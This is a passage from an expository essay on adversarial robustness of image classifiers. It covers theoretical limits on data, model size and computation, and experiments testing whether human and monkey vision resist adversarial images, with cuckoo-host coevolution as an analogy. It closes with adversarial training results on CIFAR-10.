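Raghunathan and colleagues also explain how training on altered examples can reduce accuracy even when every label is correct. Suppose the right answer is always the first of three input numbers, and the training set contains only the input $(0,0,1)$, with the answer 0. A method that chooses the smallest weights that fit will set all three to zero. If we add the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct answer, 1, the method will choose $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ instead. The first weight is now closer to its correct value of 1, but the second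 has moved away from its correct value of 0. If the three input numbers are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The problem disappears when there are enough examples to determine all three weights.

More training data can increase or reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that this loss shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when images were few and reduced it when they were plentiful. A proof by another team, which Raghunathan and colleagues describe, allows for both results. It shows that the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero when the attacker is weak, but remains even with infinite data when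 the attacker is strong enough to change the right answer.

More images help even if they are unlabelled. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels the extra images, and a second network trains adversarially on these and the original ones. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images and the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
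|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 to 3.4 points and raised robust accuracy by almost 13 points. When the attacker could rotate and shift the images instead of changing pixel values, even adversarial training without extra images did not lower clean accuracy, which went from 94.6% to 95.0%, while robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

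Making a model robust lowers its accuracy, whatever the training method, if some inputs can be classified only by cues that an attacker can reverse. On CIFAR-10, extra data removed more than half of that loss in accuracy, and nobody has proved that the rest is unavoidable.

### Training data

A learner may need far more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes centred on opposite points, $\theta$ and $-\theta$, with bell-curve noise around each centre. For example, suppose the data has 10,000 dimensions, every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 6.

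One example $x$ from the first class is enough to build an accurate classifier, which uses the coordinates of $x$ as weights. For a new input from the same class, the weighted sum averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,700, so the sum has the correct sign more than 99% of the time.

But the weights are mostly noise, since each is $+1$ or $-1$ plus an error of around 6. These errors largely cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them all add up by moving every coordinate by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the sum. The attack lowers the sum by about 24,000 and flips almost every answer. If we average 100 examples, the error in each weight falls to about 0.6. The same attack then lowers the sum by only about 5,100, and almost every answer stays right.

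In general, one example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy against a fixed budget takes a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt d$. Here $\sqrt d$ is 100, though about 20 examples would be enough. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, apart from a logarithmic factor, every learning algorithm needs at least order $\sqrt d$ examples, because smaller samples don't contain enough information about $\theta$.

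The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every coordinate is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ before the attack. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes small changes, so one example is again enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to an ordinary digit network made it almost as robust as the best defences of the time against changes of up to 0.1.

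For colour photographs, no such simple trick is known, and data do seem to be a bottleneck. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes much of the difficulty to the failure of robust classifiers to generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. A training method can't create missing information, but self-training can get some of it from unlabelled images, which are much cheaper to collect.

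### Model size

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. A small constant makes a classifier robust as long as its scores are clearly on the right side. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on this constant for models that fit noisy data. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits,

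$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A model can fit $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ with about $n$ parameters, but its Lipschitz constant is then of order $\sqrt d$. The model needs about $nd$ parameters to keep that constant from growing with $d$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. If the data are spread out, concentration of measure keeps the values of any one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ close together. The function can't be near $+1$ on a sizeable share of inputs and near $-1$ on another, so at least one of these sets has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. For the function to fit $n$ random labels, about $n/2$ of the inputs must fall in that set, which happens with a probability of roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model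 with $p$ parameters gives roughly $e^{p}$ different functions to try, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

The number $nd$ is also the number of pixel values in the training set. Bubeck and Sellke show that storing these values and the labels is enough to fit the data smoothly. Their function places a smooth bump over each stored image and needs $n(d+1)$ parameters, but it outputs zero for any image far from the stored ones. The law therefore concerns smooth fitting of the training data, not robust accuracy on new images.

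The figure of 154 million assumes that CIFAR-10 images vary freely in all 3,072 dimensions. If they vary in far fewer, $d$ should be this smaller effective dimension. For the 60,000 handwritten digits in the training set, setting $d$ to the full 784 pixels gives 47 million parameters. But in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. That is closer to the 3 million at which robust accuracy reached 95%, though they call the comparison highly speculative.

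For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they guess an effective dimension in the thousands and predict that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained robustly on it at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, and they suggest that this shortfall may be why no robust ImageNet model existed. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would reduce the requirement to 0.6 billion parameters, within the range of existing networks. They warn that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Because $d$ is so uncertain, we can't use the law to determine whether current networks are too small.

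The factor $d$ also depends on the data being spread out, which natural images don't seem to be. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption and proves a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. For CIFAR-10, this guarantees only that a smooth fit needs about 50,000 parameters. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which extreme values are more common than under a bell curve. The original bound still holds if the model isn't too large for the number of examples. For much larger models the bound weakens, and it guarantees only that a smooth fit needs about $n\sqrt d$ parameters, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. Peter constructed data for which this weakening actually occurs.

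A training method can avoid the law by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that training could stop once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments in which stopping early improved robustness. Compressing a large trained network into a small one doesn't help, because the law applies to the small network too. A large model isn't always enough either. Peter cites a proof that networks with random, untrained internal features remain fragile at any size, at least by that proof's measure of sensitivity.

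### Computation

Even if a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, finding it may take too long. Bubeck and colleagues proved that few examples are enough by using a method that tests every candidate classifier on the training data under attack and keeps the best. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With $2^{3072}$ candidates, it would need a few thousand examples multiplied by a moderate constant, but no computer could test every candidate.

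For some tasks, a robust classifier exists but probably can't be learned efficiently. The cryptographic construction by Bubeck and colleagues uses a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random string into a longer one that nobody can efficiently tell from true randomness. Every input in the first class is a 0 followed by the generator's output, and every input in the second is a 1 followed by truly random bits. Without an attacker, the task is trivial to learn because the first bit identifies the class. If an attacker sets that bit to 0, the classifier has to tell pseudorandom bits from random ones. Someone with the generator's secret key can do this, so a robust classifier exists, but anyone who could efficiently learn one from examples could break the generator.

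Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the classifier with the key in this example runs efficiently only if the attacker changes a small, fixed number of bits, because it has to try every combination of changes. They fixed this by using error-correcting codes, which can restore a damaged message, to build tasks whose robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. They also constructed tasks on which every robust classifier takes too long to run, so even a perfect training method would not help.

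These constructions are artificial because they combine an obvious but fragile cue with a code designed to be unreadable. Without that cue, nobody could learn to classify the inputs. In a photograph of a dog, the robust evidence is visible in the shape of the head and legs. The theorems also imply that an efficient learner does no better than guessing under attack, whereas robust self-training reached 63% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Photographs therefore can't be as hard as these tasks, although a milder form of the same problem could still explain some of the remaining errors.

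Checking a classifier's robustness also takes a lot of computation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* notes that computing a network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every network. Designers can avoid this computation by building networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, for which a simple calculation gives a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy.

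### What learning theory guarantees

The results so far concern particular tasks or kinds of data, but learning theorists also ask how many examples are enough for any data distribution and any attack. The answer depends on the VC dimension $v$ of the set of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Without attacks, if one of the classifiers is perfect, the number of examples needed is proportional to $v$ divided by the acceptable error rate.

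Robust learning looked much harder. In 2019 Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro showed that an idealised form of adversarial training can fail even when $v=1$, data are unlimited and a perfectly robust classifier exists. Any other method that has to choose a single classifier from the set also fails on their task. They found a method that works by combining several classifiers, but the number of examples it needs might grow exponentially with $v$.

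Two papers closed this exponential gap. In August 2026, Montasser proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that a number of examples proportional to $v$ is enough if the set contains a perfectly robust classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same in September, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They also found the best possible rate for coming close to the best classifier in the set when none is perfect. In both cases, robust learning needs only a constant factor more data than ordinary learning does in the worst case.

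Both methods train many classifiers on random parts of the data, each as robustly as possible, and take a majority vote. A single classifier can fail on most new inputs because the attacker sees it before choosing how to alter each input. But any one altered input usually fools only a small share of the classifiers. The vote fails only if a single change fools at least half of them, and for most inputs no such change exists.

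Hanneke and Shaeiri prove this by counting. They leave out each of $m$ training examples in turn and ask whether an attacker could make the remaining classifiers' vote misclassify it. A classifier trained on an example classifies every altered version of it correctly, so only classifiers that weren't trained on it can be wrong. If a classifier is wrong on $r$ particular examples, its random half of the data must have excluded all $r$, which has probability $2^{-r}$. A set of classifiers with VC dimension $v$ can produce only a limited number of error patterns, so large patterns are too rare to cause many failures. The vote fails on at most $60v$ examples, however large $m$ is. With $v=100$ and a million examples, that is at most 0.6%.

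This doesn't contradict the $\sqrt d$ gap that Schmidt and colleagues proved. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of about $d$, so with 10,000 dimensions the worst case requires on the order of 10,000 examples, with or without an attacker. The task that Schmidt and colleagues studied is far easier, requiring one example for clean accuracy and at most about 100 for robust accuracy. Robustness therefore requires many more examples on that task, even though it doesn't increase the worst-case rate.

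Some of the burden also shifts from data to computation. Montasser proved that robust learning may need as many as $2^{v+1}-1$ training runs, and that for some sets of classifiers no amount of data can make up for doing fewer. In ordinary learning, three runs and a vote are enough. For many natural sets, including linear classifiers, the number of runs needed for robust learning grows only in proportion to $v$ or a power of $v$. But the theory assumes that each run finds the most robust classifier for its data, which adversarial training of a neural network can only approximate.

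The guarantees also provide little information about large networks, whose VC dimension usually exceeds the number of training images. But they are a reason to test whether a vote among networks, each trained adversarially on a different random half of the data, would narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones, as Hanneke and Shaeiri ask.

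## Are brains, which evolved among adversaries, robust?

Many researchers think human vision is a robust image classifier. Animals have been deceiving one another for hundreds of millions of years. Moths look like bark, harmless flies look like wasps, and anglerfish dangle lures that look like food. Animals that were easy to fool lost food, mates or their lives, so natural selection should have favoured perception that is hard to fool. Human vision does seem to resist the small changes that made AlexNet label pictures of other things as ostriches. If people are robust, the task itself can't be what makes networks fragile.

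Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, pointed out that the argument could also go the other way. If the brain resisted these attacks, that would show that a similar mechanism is possible in machines. But if it succumbed to them, that would suggest giving up on robust models and building systems that stay secure even though some parts are fragile. We therefore need to check whether people are robust and whether adversaries made them so.

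### Showing people the images that fool networks

Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, because an attack that works on many networks is more likely to fool a new one. They put a layer in front of each network that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. They let each pixel change by up to 32 brightness levels, four times the usual limit. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then a burst of masking patterns, and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

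People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. Any heavy noise might have this effect, so the team also tested the same alterations turned upside down before being added, and these caused fewer mistakes. A later account of the experiment, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), puts the difference in error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, neither label was right. For example, people might have to call an aeroplane altered towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's label more than half the time, so the alterations were pushing them towards a particular answer as well as degrading the picture.

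With unlimited time, people were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations. The brain has many feedback connections that the networks lacked, and with enough time these may correct the error. Alternatively, people who look for longer may be just as vulnerable, but to different attacks that can't be found using these networks.

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and let people look for as long as they wanted before choosing. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, for example an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck". In some trials they asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments. On average, they picked the version the networks favoured between 53% and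 57% of the time.

Even a change of two levels had a reliable but tiny effect. People chose in line with the attack on 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to make the images did so on 85.3%. Even at 16 levels, people made few mistakes when asked to name what was in a single altered picture. The experiments show that people respond to some of the same faint patterns as networks but, unlike networks, rarely base their answers on them.

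Stronger claims of similarity between people and machines have weaker support. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could guess the labels machines would give to a wide range of adversarial images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) attributed much of this to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When it controlled for such factors, agreement between people and machines fell to near chance.

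### Better attacks on human vision

Those attacks all came from networks that process images rather differently from people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) instead used adversarially trained networks to alter photographs of animals. They showed people each photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. They kept each altered photograph within a distance of 30 from the original, on a scale where two photographs are typically about 130 apart. People cope easily with random noise of that size.

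Image alterations made using an ordinary network barely affected people's answers, but alterations of the same size made using an adversarially trained network changed them about 90% of the time. When the alterations were designed to make people choose a particular wrong category, they chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. The attacker's choice of network therefore explains much of the earlier failure to fool people.

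A length of 30 is a generous budget, since changing every value in one of these images by the usual 8/255 would give a total length of only about 12. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had shown that a budget above 20 is enough to fool people by pasting in a different object. But when Gaziv and colleagues blended in a real picture from the target category, using the same budget as the network, it had no effect. The network had evidently found a far more efficient way to make a dog look like a cat. If most people now see a cat, though, it isn't clear that they are wrong.

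Every claim about human robustness is complicated by how the right answer is defined. For photographs, it is whatever people say when they look carefully. An attack that changes most people's considered judgement therefore changes the right answer, so by this standard people can't be fooled as a group. Elsayed and colleagues avoided the problem by checking hurried viewers' answers against those of unhurried viewers, and noted that anyone who wants to fool unhurried viewers will need a better source of truth. Restricting attacks to small changes doesn't entirely remove the problem. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within a budget of 8/255 that also change what people see.

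We can compare robustness without deciding which answer is right by measuring how large a change to an image it takes to shift the response. People had a real but modest advantage on this measure. They typically needed a change about twice as large as the one needed for a second adversarially trained network that had not been used to make the images.

### Attacking a monkey's neurons

In 2022 the same laboratory had attacked brain cells directly. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. They measured a site's sensitivity as the largest change in its response that an attack of length $\varepsilon$ produced, averaged over images and divided by the site's normal variation:

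$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\leq\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big].$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is how strongly site $i$ responds to image $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to unaltered images. The same formula applies to a unit in an artificial network.

The team found the attacks by fitting an adversarially trained network to the monkey's responses and attacking the fitted network. They showed the resulting images to the monkey, used its responses to improve the fit, and repeated this over six days. The neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks.

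A change of length 1 is smaller than turning one pixel from black to white. People asked whether two pictures were identical could not detect it, but the neurons responded to it. A change of about 2.5 could make a site respond to its least preferred kind of image as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred kind. At length 10, the attacked images drove sites to 310 spikes a second on average, compared with 216 for their most preferred kind.

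In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) extended this to three monkeys and to chosen groups of neurons. They recorded one day, fitted a network overnight and showed the monkeys altered images the next day. In one example, a site that fired between 54 and 294 spikes a second for ordinary pictures averaged 514 for nearly indistinguishable versions of them, while its neighbours hardly changed. The fitted network predicted that each picture would need its own alteration, unlike in the two-layer networks described earlier, where a single alteration could work on every picture.

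Sensitive neurons don't necessarily make an animal misidentify what it sees. Guo and colleagues called their result an apparent paradox and suggested that monkeys' recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that later stages may correct errors by combining signals from many neurons. Neither experiment measured what the monkeys thought they saw. But the results do rule out one version of the existence argument, in which each stage of the visual system is robust and engineers only have to copy it.

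### Nobody can compute gradients through a brain

Nobody can calculate a gradient for a living brain as an attacker does for a network, so researchers designed all the attacks above on a substitute model. The sensitivity measured in the neurons in Guo's study and the 90% disruption that Gaziv and colleagues found in people are therefore lower bounds.

Estimating the gradient by experiment would take far too long. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an experimenter changed one value at a time and showed the monkey five images a second, one gradient would take more than eight hours, even if neurons responded identically each time, which they don't. When Guo and colleagues attacked artificial units, they ran 100 searches of 250 steps for each image. At that rate, the same attack on a neuron would take about 24 years. Cleverer sampling would shorten this, but attacks on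 brains would still be far weaker than those on networks.

How easy a neuron seems to manipulate depends heavily on which network substitutes for the brain. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one to recordings from two macaques. Both predicted the neurons' responses to natural photographs about equally well. They then used each network to design series of images that should raise or lower a neuron's activity in steps. In the first monkey, the correlation with the intended steps was 0.855 for images from the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for images from the ordinary one. An experimenter with only the ordinary network would have greatly underestimated how easily the neurons can be manipulated.

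In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested 14 ordinary networks that predict human brain scans well. Imperceptible changes to a photograph threw the predictions far off, but changes that worked on one network often had no effect on another. Attacks designed on a network standing in for the brain likely fail on people because they exploit quirks of that network, so their failure is weak evidence that people are robust.

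*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much it matters whether a system is the one being attacked. For pairs drawn from four adversarially trained networks, the study searched an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently labelled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a racing car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On images made against it, each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The average for each pair had to be 50%, because the two networks always disagreed and so exactly one of them matched each choice. One network in a pair could still have matched people throughout, but none came close to doing so.

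On images made against other networks, the same four agreed with people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. Not being the target raised their scores by about 15 to 20 points. The people in the experiment were never the target, so a fairer comparison uses 17 further robust networks that had no part in making the images. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Some of the human advantage therefore remains when neither side is under direct attack, but nobody knows how much would remain if the images targeted people.

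Attacks on particular people have begun in a small way. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people on images lying between two handwritten digits. They tuned a network to each person's answers, then used pairs of these networks to create images meant to make two chosen people disagree. These images succeeded more often than random ones. The people made no mistakes, since an ambiguous digit has no right answer, but an attacker would need the same method, which builds a private model to stand in for one person's vision.

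*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also raised the possibility, in 2023, that people have adversarial examples and that these are hard to find because experiments are expensive and the brain is a black box. Human vision has passed only transfer tests, not the adaptive tests that researchers expect machine defences to pass.

### Cuckoos and their hosts

Animals have faced adaptive attacks for far longer than machine learning models have, and biologists can measure the results. The best-studied case is the common cuckoo, a brood parasite that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The cuckoo chick hatches early and pushes the other eggs out, so a host that fails to spot the foreign egg usually loses its whole brood. Many hosts have evolved to recognise and throw out odd eggs, and cuckoos have evolved eggs that look like those of their hosts.

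In the 1980s Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke tested this by putting painted model eggs into nests. Species that cuckoos commonly use as hosts often rejected eggs unlike their own. Species that cuckoos can't use, such as those that feed their young seeds, mostly accepted them. Meadow pipits and wagtails in Iceland, where cuckoos don't breed, rejected fewer eggs than the same species in Britain.

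Egg rejection can also fade quickly. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, cuckoos laid in 26% of reed warbler nests in 1985 and in no more than 6% by the mid-1990s. Over roughly the same period, the share of model eggs that the warblers rejected fell from about 75% to 25%. Brooke, Davies and David Noble calculated that this was too fast for genetic change alone. The birds were probably adjusting their behaviour to the risk of parasitism.

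They have a reason to do so, because egg recognition makes mistakes. Suppose that a suspicious warbler throws out one egg. If the nest contains a cuckoo egg and the bird picks the right one, it saves three chicks. If there was no cuckoo, it loses one of its own. When a share $q$ of nests contains a cuckoo egg, suspicion pays only if

$$3q>1-q ,$$

so only if more than a quarter of nests are affected. These are round numbers, but Davies, Brooke and Alex Kacelnik found a similar threshold for reed warblers facing good mimics, between about a fifth and two fifths of nests. Below it, a host does better by accepting every egg. This is the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy again, and at a low enough rate of attack, selection favours the fragile solution.

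A defence can also lie in the data an animal has to classify. In Africa, village weavers' eggs differ greatly between females but very little within a clutch, so a foreign egg stands out. People took these birds to Mauritius and Hispaniola, away from the African cuckoo that lays imitation eggs in their nests. David Lahti reported in 2005 that the eggs of these island birds had become more alike between females and more variable within clutches, which weakened the defence.

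### Running to stay in place

When adversaries evolve together, each improvement on one side makes the other side's current methods less effective. Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973, naming it after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. He had found that in many groups of organisms, the risk of extinction doesn't fall as the group gets older, as it should if species became better at surviving. He argued that this is because each species' enemies and competitors keep evolving too.

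Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues tested the idea in 2007 with water fleas and a bacterium that infects them. Both leave dormant forms in pond mud, so the team could revive hosts and parasites from different years and mix them. On average, parasites infected hosts from their own time better than hosts from earlier or later years. The old hosts had been vulnerable to the parasites of their time rather than weak in general, much as published defences have often withstood old attacks but failed against new ones.

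In Zambia, Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens found that the eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia, a small warbler, and of the cuckoo finch, which lays its eggs in prinia nests, had both changed colour within about 40 years. Such co-evolution does not seem to reliably produce hosts that cannot be fooled. Some hosts seem to have escaped their parasites, but many are still fooled after a very long time. This evidence does not settle whether a similar process would do better inside a computer.

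### Weaknesses that selection left in place

Reed warblers scrutinise eggs, yet they will feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size. In 1993 Arnon Lotem suggested that this is because learning to recognise chicks is riskier than learning to recognise eggs. A young host can learn what its own eggs look like from its first clutch, because even a parasitised nest usually contains some of them. But a cuckoo chick destroys its nestmates, so a bird that learned from a parasitised first brood would conclude that its young look like cuckoos, and would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. Not learning can therefore be safer when the attacker controls the training data. Some hosts nevertheless reject cuckoo chicks. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia, for example, abandon about 40% of nests that contain a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick.

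Many other weaknesses persist because nothing has exploited them. Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that an oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own. Herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to be fed, peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call artificial signals that provoke a stronger response than the natural ones supernormal stimuli. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with brown beer bottles.

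The explanation is almost the same as the one given earlier for networks. "The bigger the egg, the better" is a simple rule that works on every egg an oystercatcher normally meets. Because the birds didn't encounter giant eggs, there was no selection pressure for an upper limit. These animals' ancestors also lived among predators and mimics for many generations, but that history didn't protect them from a new kind of attack.

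### How much the argument can still support

No human ancestor met an enemy that used gradients to adjust individual pixels. If animals evolve defences only against attacks they meet, human resistance to such changes is probably a by-product of how the visual system works rather than a defence that evolved against them.

Several features of brains could make them more robust than artificial networks. Veerabadran and colleagues list richer experience than a set of photographs, goals other than naming objects, an understanding of three-dimensional scenes, and feedback connections. Experiments with networks give some support for each. Neurons are also noisy, and *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that similar noise makes both vision and hearing networks more robust, though they perform somewhat worse on clean inputs. Noise can also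 hide the gradients that attacks use, so these gains need to be tested with attacks adapted to the defense. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) gives more direct evidence from networks trained to classify images while matching activity recorded from human visual areas. Networks matched to later areas in the visual pathway were more robust. Something in those signals improves robustness, even though the individual neurons that carry them are easily perturbed.

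People still name photographs correctly after changes that reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero, which is good evidence that this degree of fragility isn't inherent in recognising objects. It doesn't show that any system can withstand every change within the usual size limit, because nobody has been able to attack a person that thoroughly.

Human robustness also doesn't extend much beyond vision. People fall for forged letters, false friends and investments that don't exist. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI, much of it to fraudsters who talked their victims into paying. People do have some protections unrelated to perception. An attacker can copy a published model, rehearse on it a million times and then use what works against every other copy, but a swindler can't copy a victim's brain, and no one else has the same one.

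## How far do adversarial training and scale go?

Small changes to an image rarely fool people, which suggests that networks could be much more robust than ordinary training makes them. The most direct way to improve them is to keep gradient descent but train on attacked images, with more data and larger networks. On CIFAR-10, at the usual attack budget of 8/255, this has raised robust accuracy from 0% to about 74%. Progress has slowed, and in one forecast accuracy levels off near 90%, apparently because some attacks within this budget change what the picture shows.

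### One training step on one picture

Take a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse and the settings that Mądry and colleagues used, a budget of 8 brightness levels and an attack of seven steps, each of 2 levels. The computer first adds a random change within the budget to each of the picture's 3,072 values. Suppose one value was 120 and is now 123. The computer then works out, for every value at once, whether raising it would increase the network's error. If so, the value goes up by 2, and otherwise it goes down by 2. Three upward steps would take our value to 129, which is more than 8 levels from 120, so the computer sets it back to 128. In symbols, each step is

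$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the direction of each change, and $\Pi$ pulls the picture back inside the budget. After the seventh step, the computer treats the result as an ordinary training picture labelled "horse" and updates the network's parameters $\theta$ once. The next time this horse comes up, the network has changed, so the attack starts again from a new random point.

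Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, explains why training can update on the attacked picture alone. If the attack has found the exact worst case and the loss is smooth, the direction that reduces the error on that picture also reduces the worst-case error. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but the error on attacked training pictures still fell steadily.

The strength of the attack used in training matters a lot. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a single large step instead of several small ones, the networks learned to handle only the narrow range of pictures that this step produces and had no robustness to multi-step attacks. Network size also matters. Very small networks trained against the multi-step attack gave every picture the same label, although the same networks could become accurate with ordinary training. This supports Christiano's guess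 that robustness requires more capacity than accuracy does.

The extra steps make adversarial training take about nine times as much computing as ordinary training for the same number of updates. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure computing in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on a picture. An ordinary update takes about 3 forward passes, while a current adversarial update, with a ten-step attack, takes about 27.

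### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It also records the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured for each network. The table lists the main advances at a budget of 8/255, or very slightly less for the 2019 variant TRADES.

| Year | What changed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
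| – | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

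Robust accuracy rose by 22 points from 2017 to 2020 and by 8 points from 2020 to 2024. The 2024 network still led the RobustBench table in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first in June.

Much of the improvement came from data. The synthetic pictures come from image generators that imitate CIFAR-10, so making them takes computing time but no new photographs. One training method on the leaderboard reached 57.09% robust accuracy when trained on the original pictures alone and 67.73% with 20 million synthetic ones, even though the second network was smaller. This fits the earlier evidence that robust networks do well on their training pictures but fail to generalise.

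*MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. There is no good evidence that this helps, though it briefly seemed to beat the record. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues scored 75.28% under AutoAttack with the modification, but an attack that allowed for the change cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. The same thing happened with another network, which scored 71.07% on its own and 68.94% with the modification.

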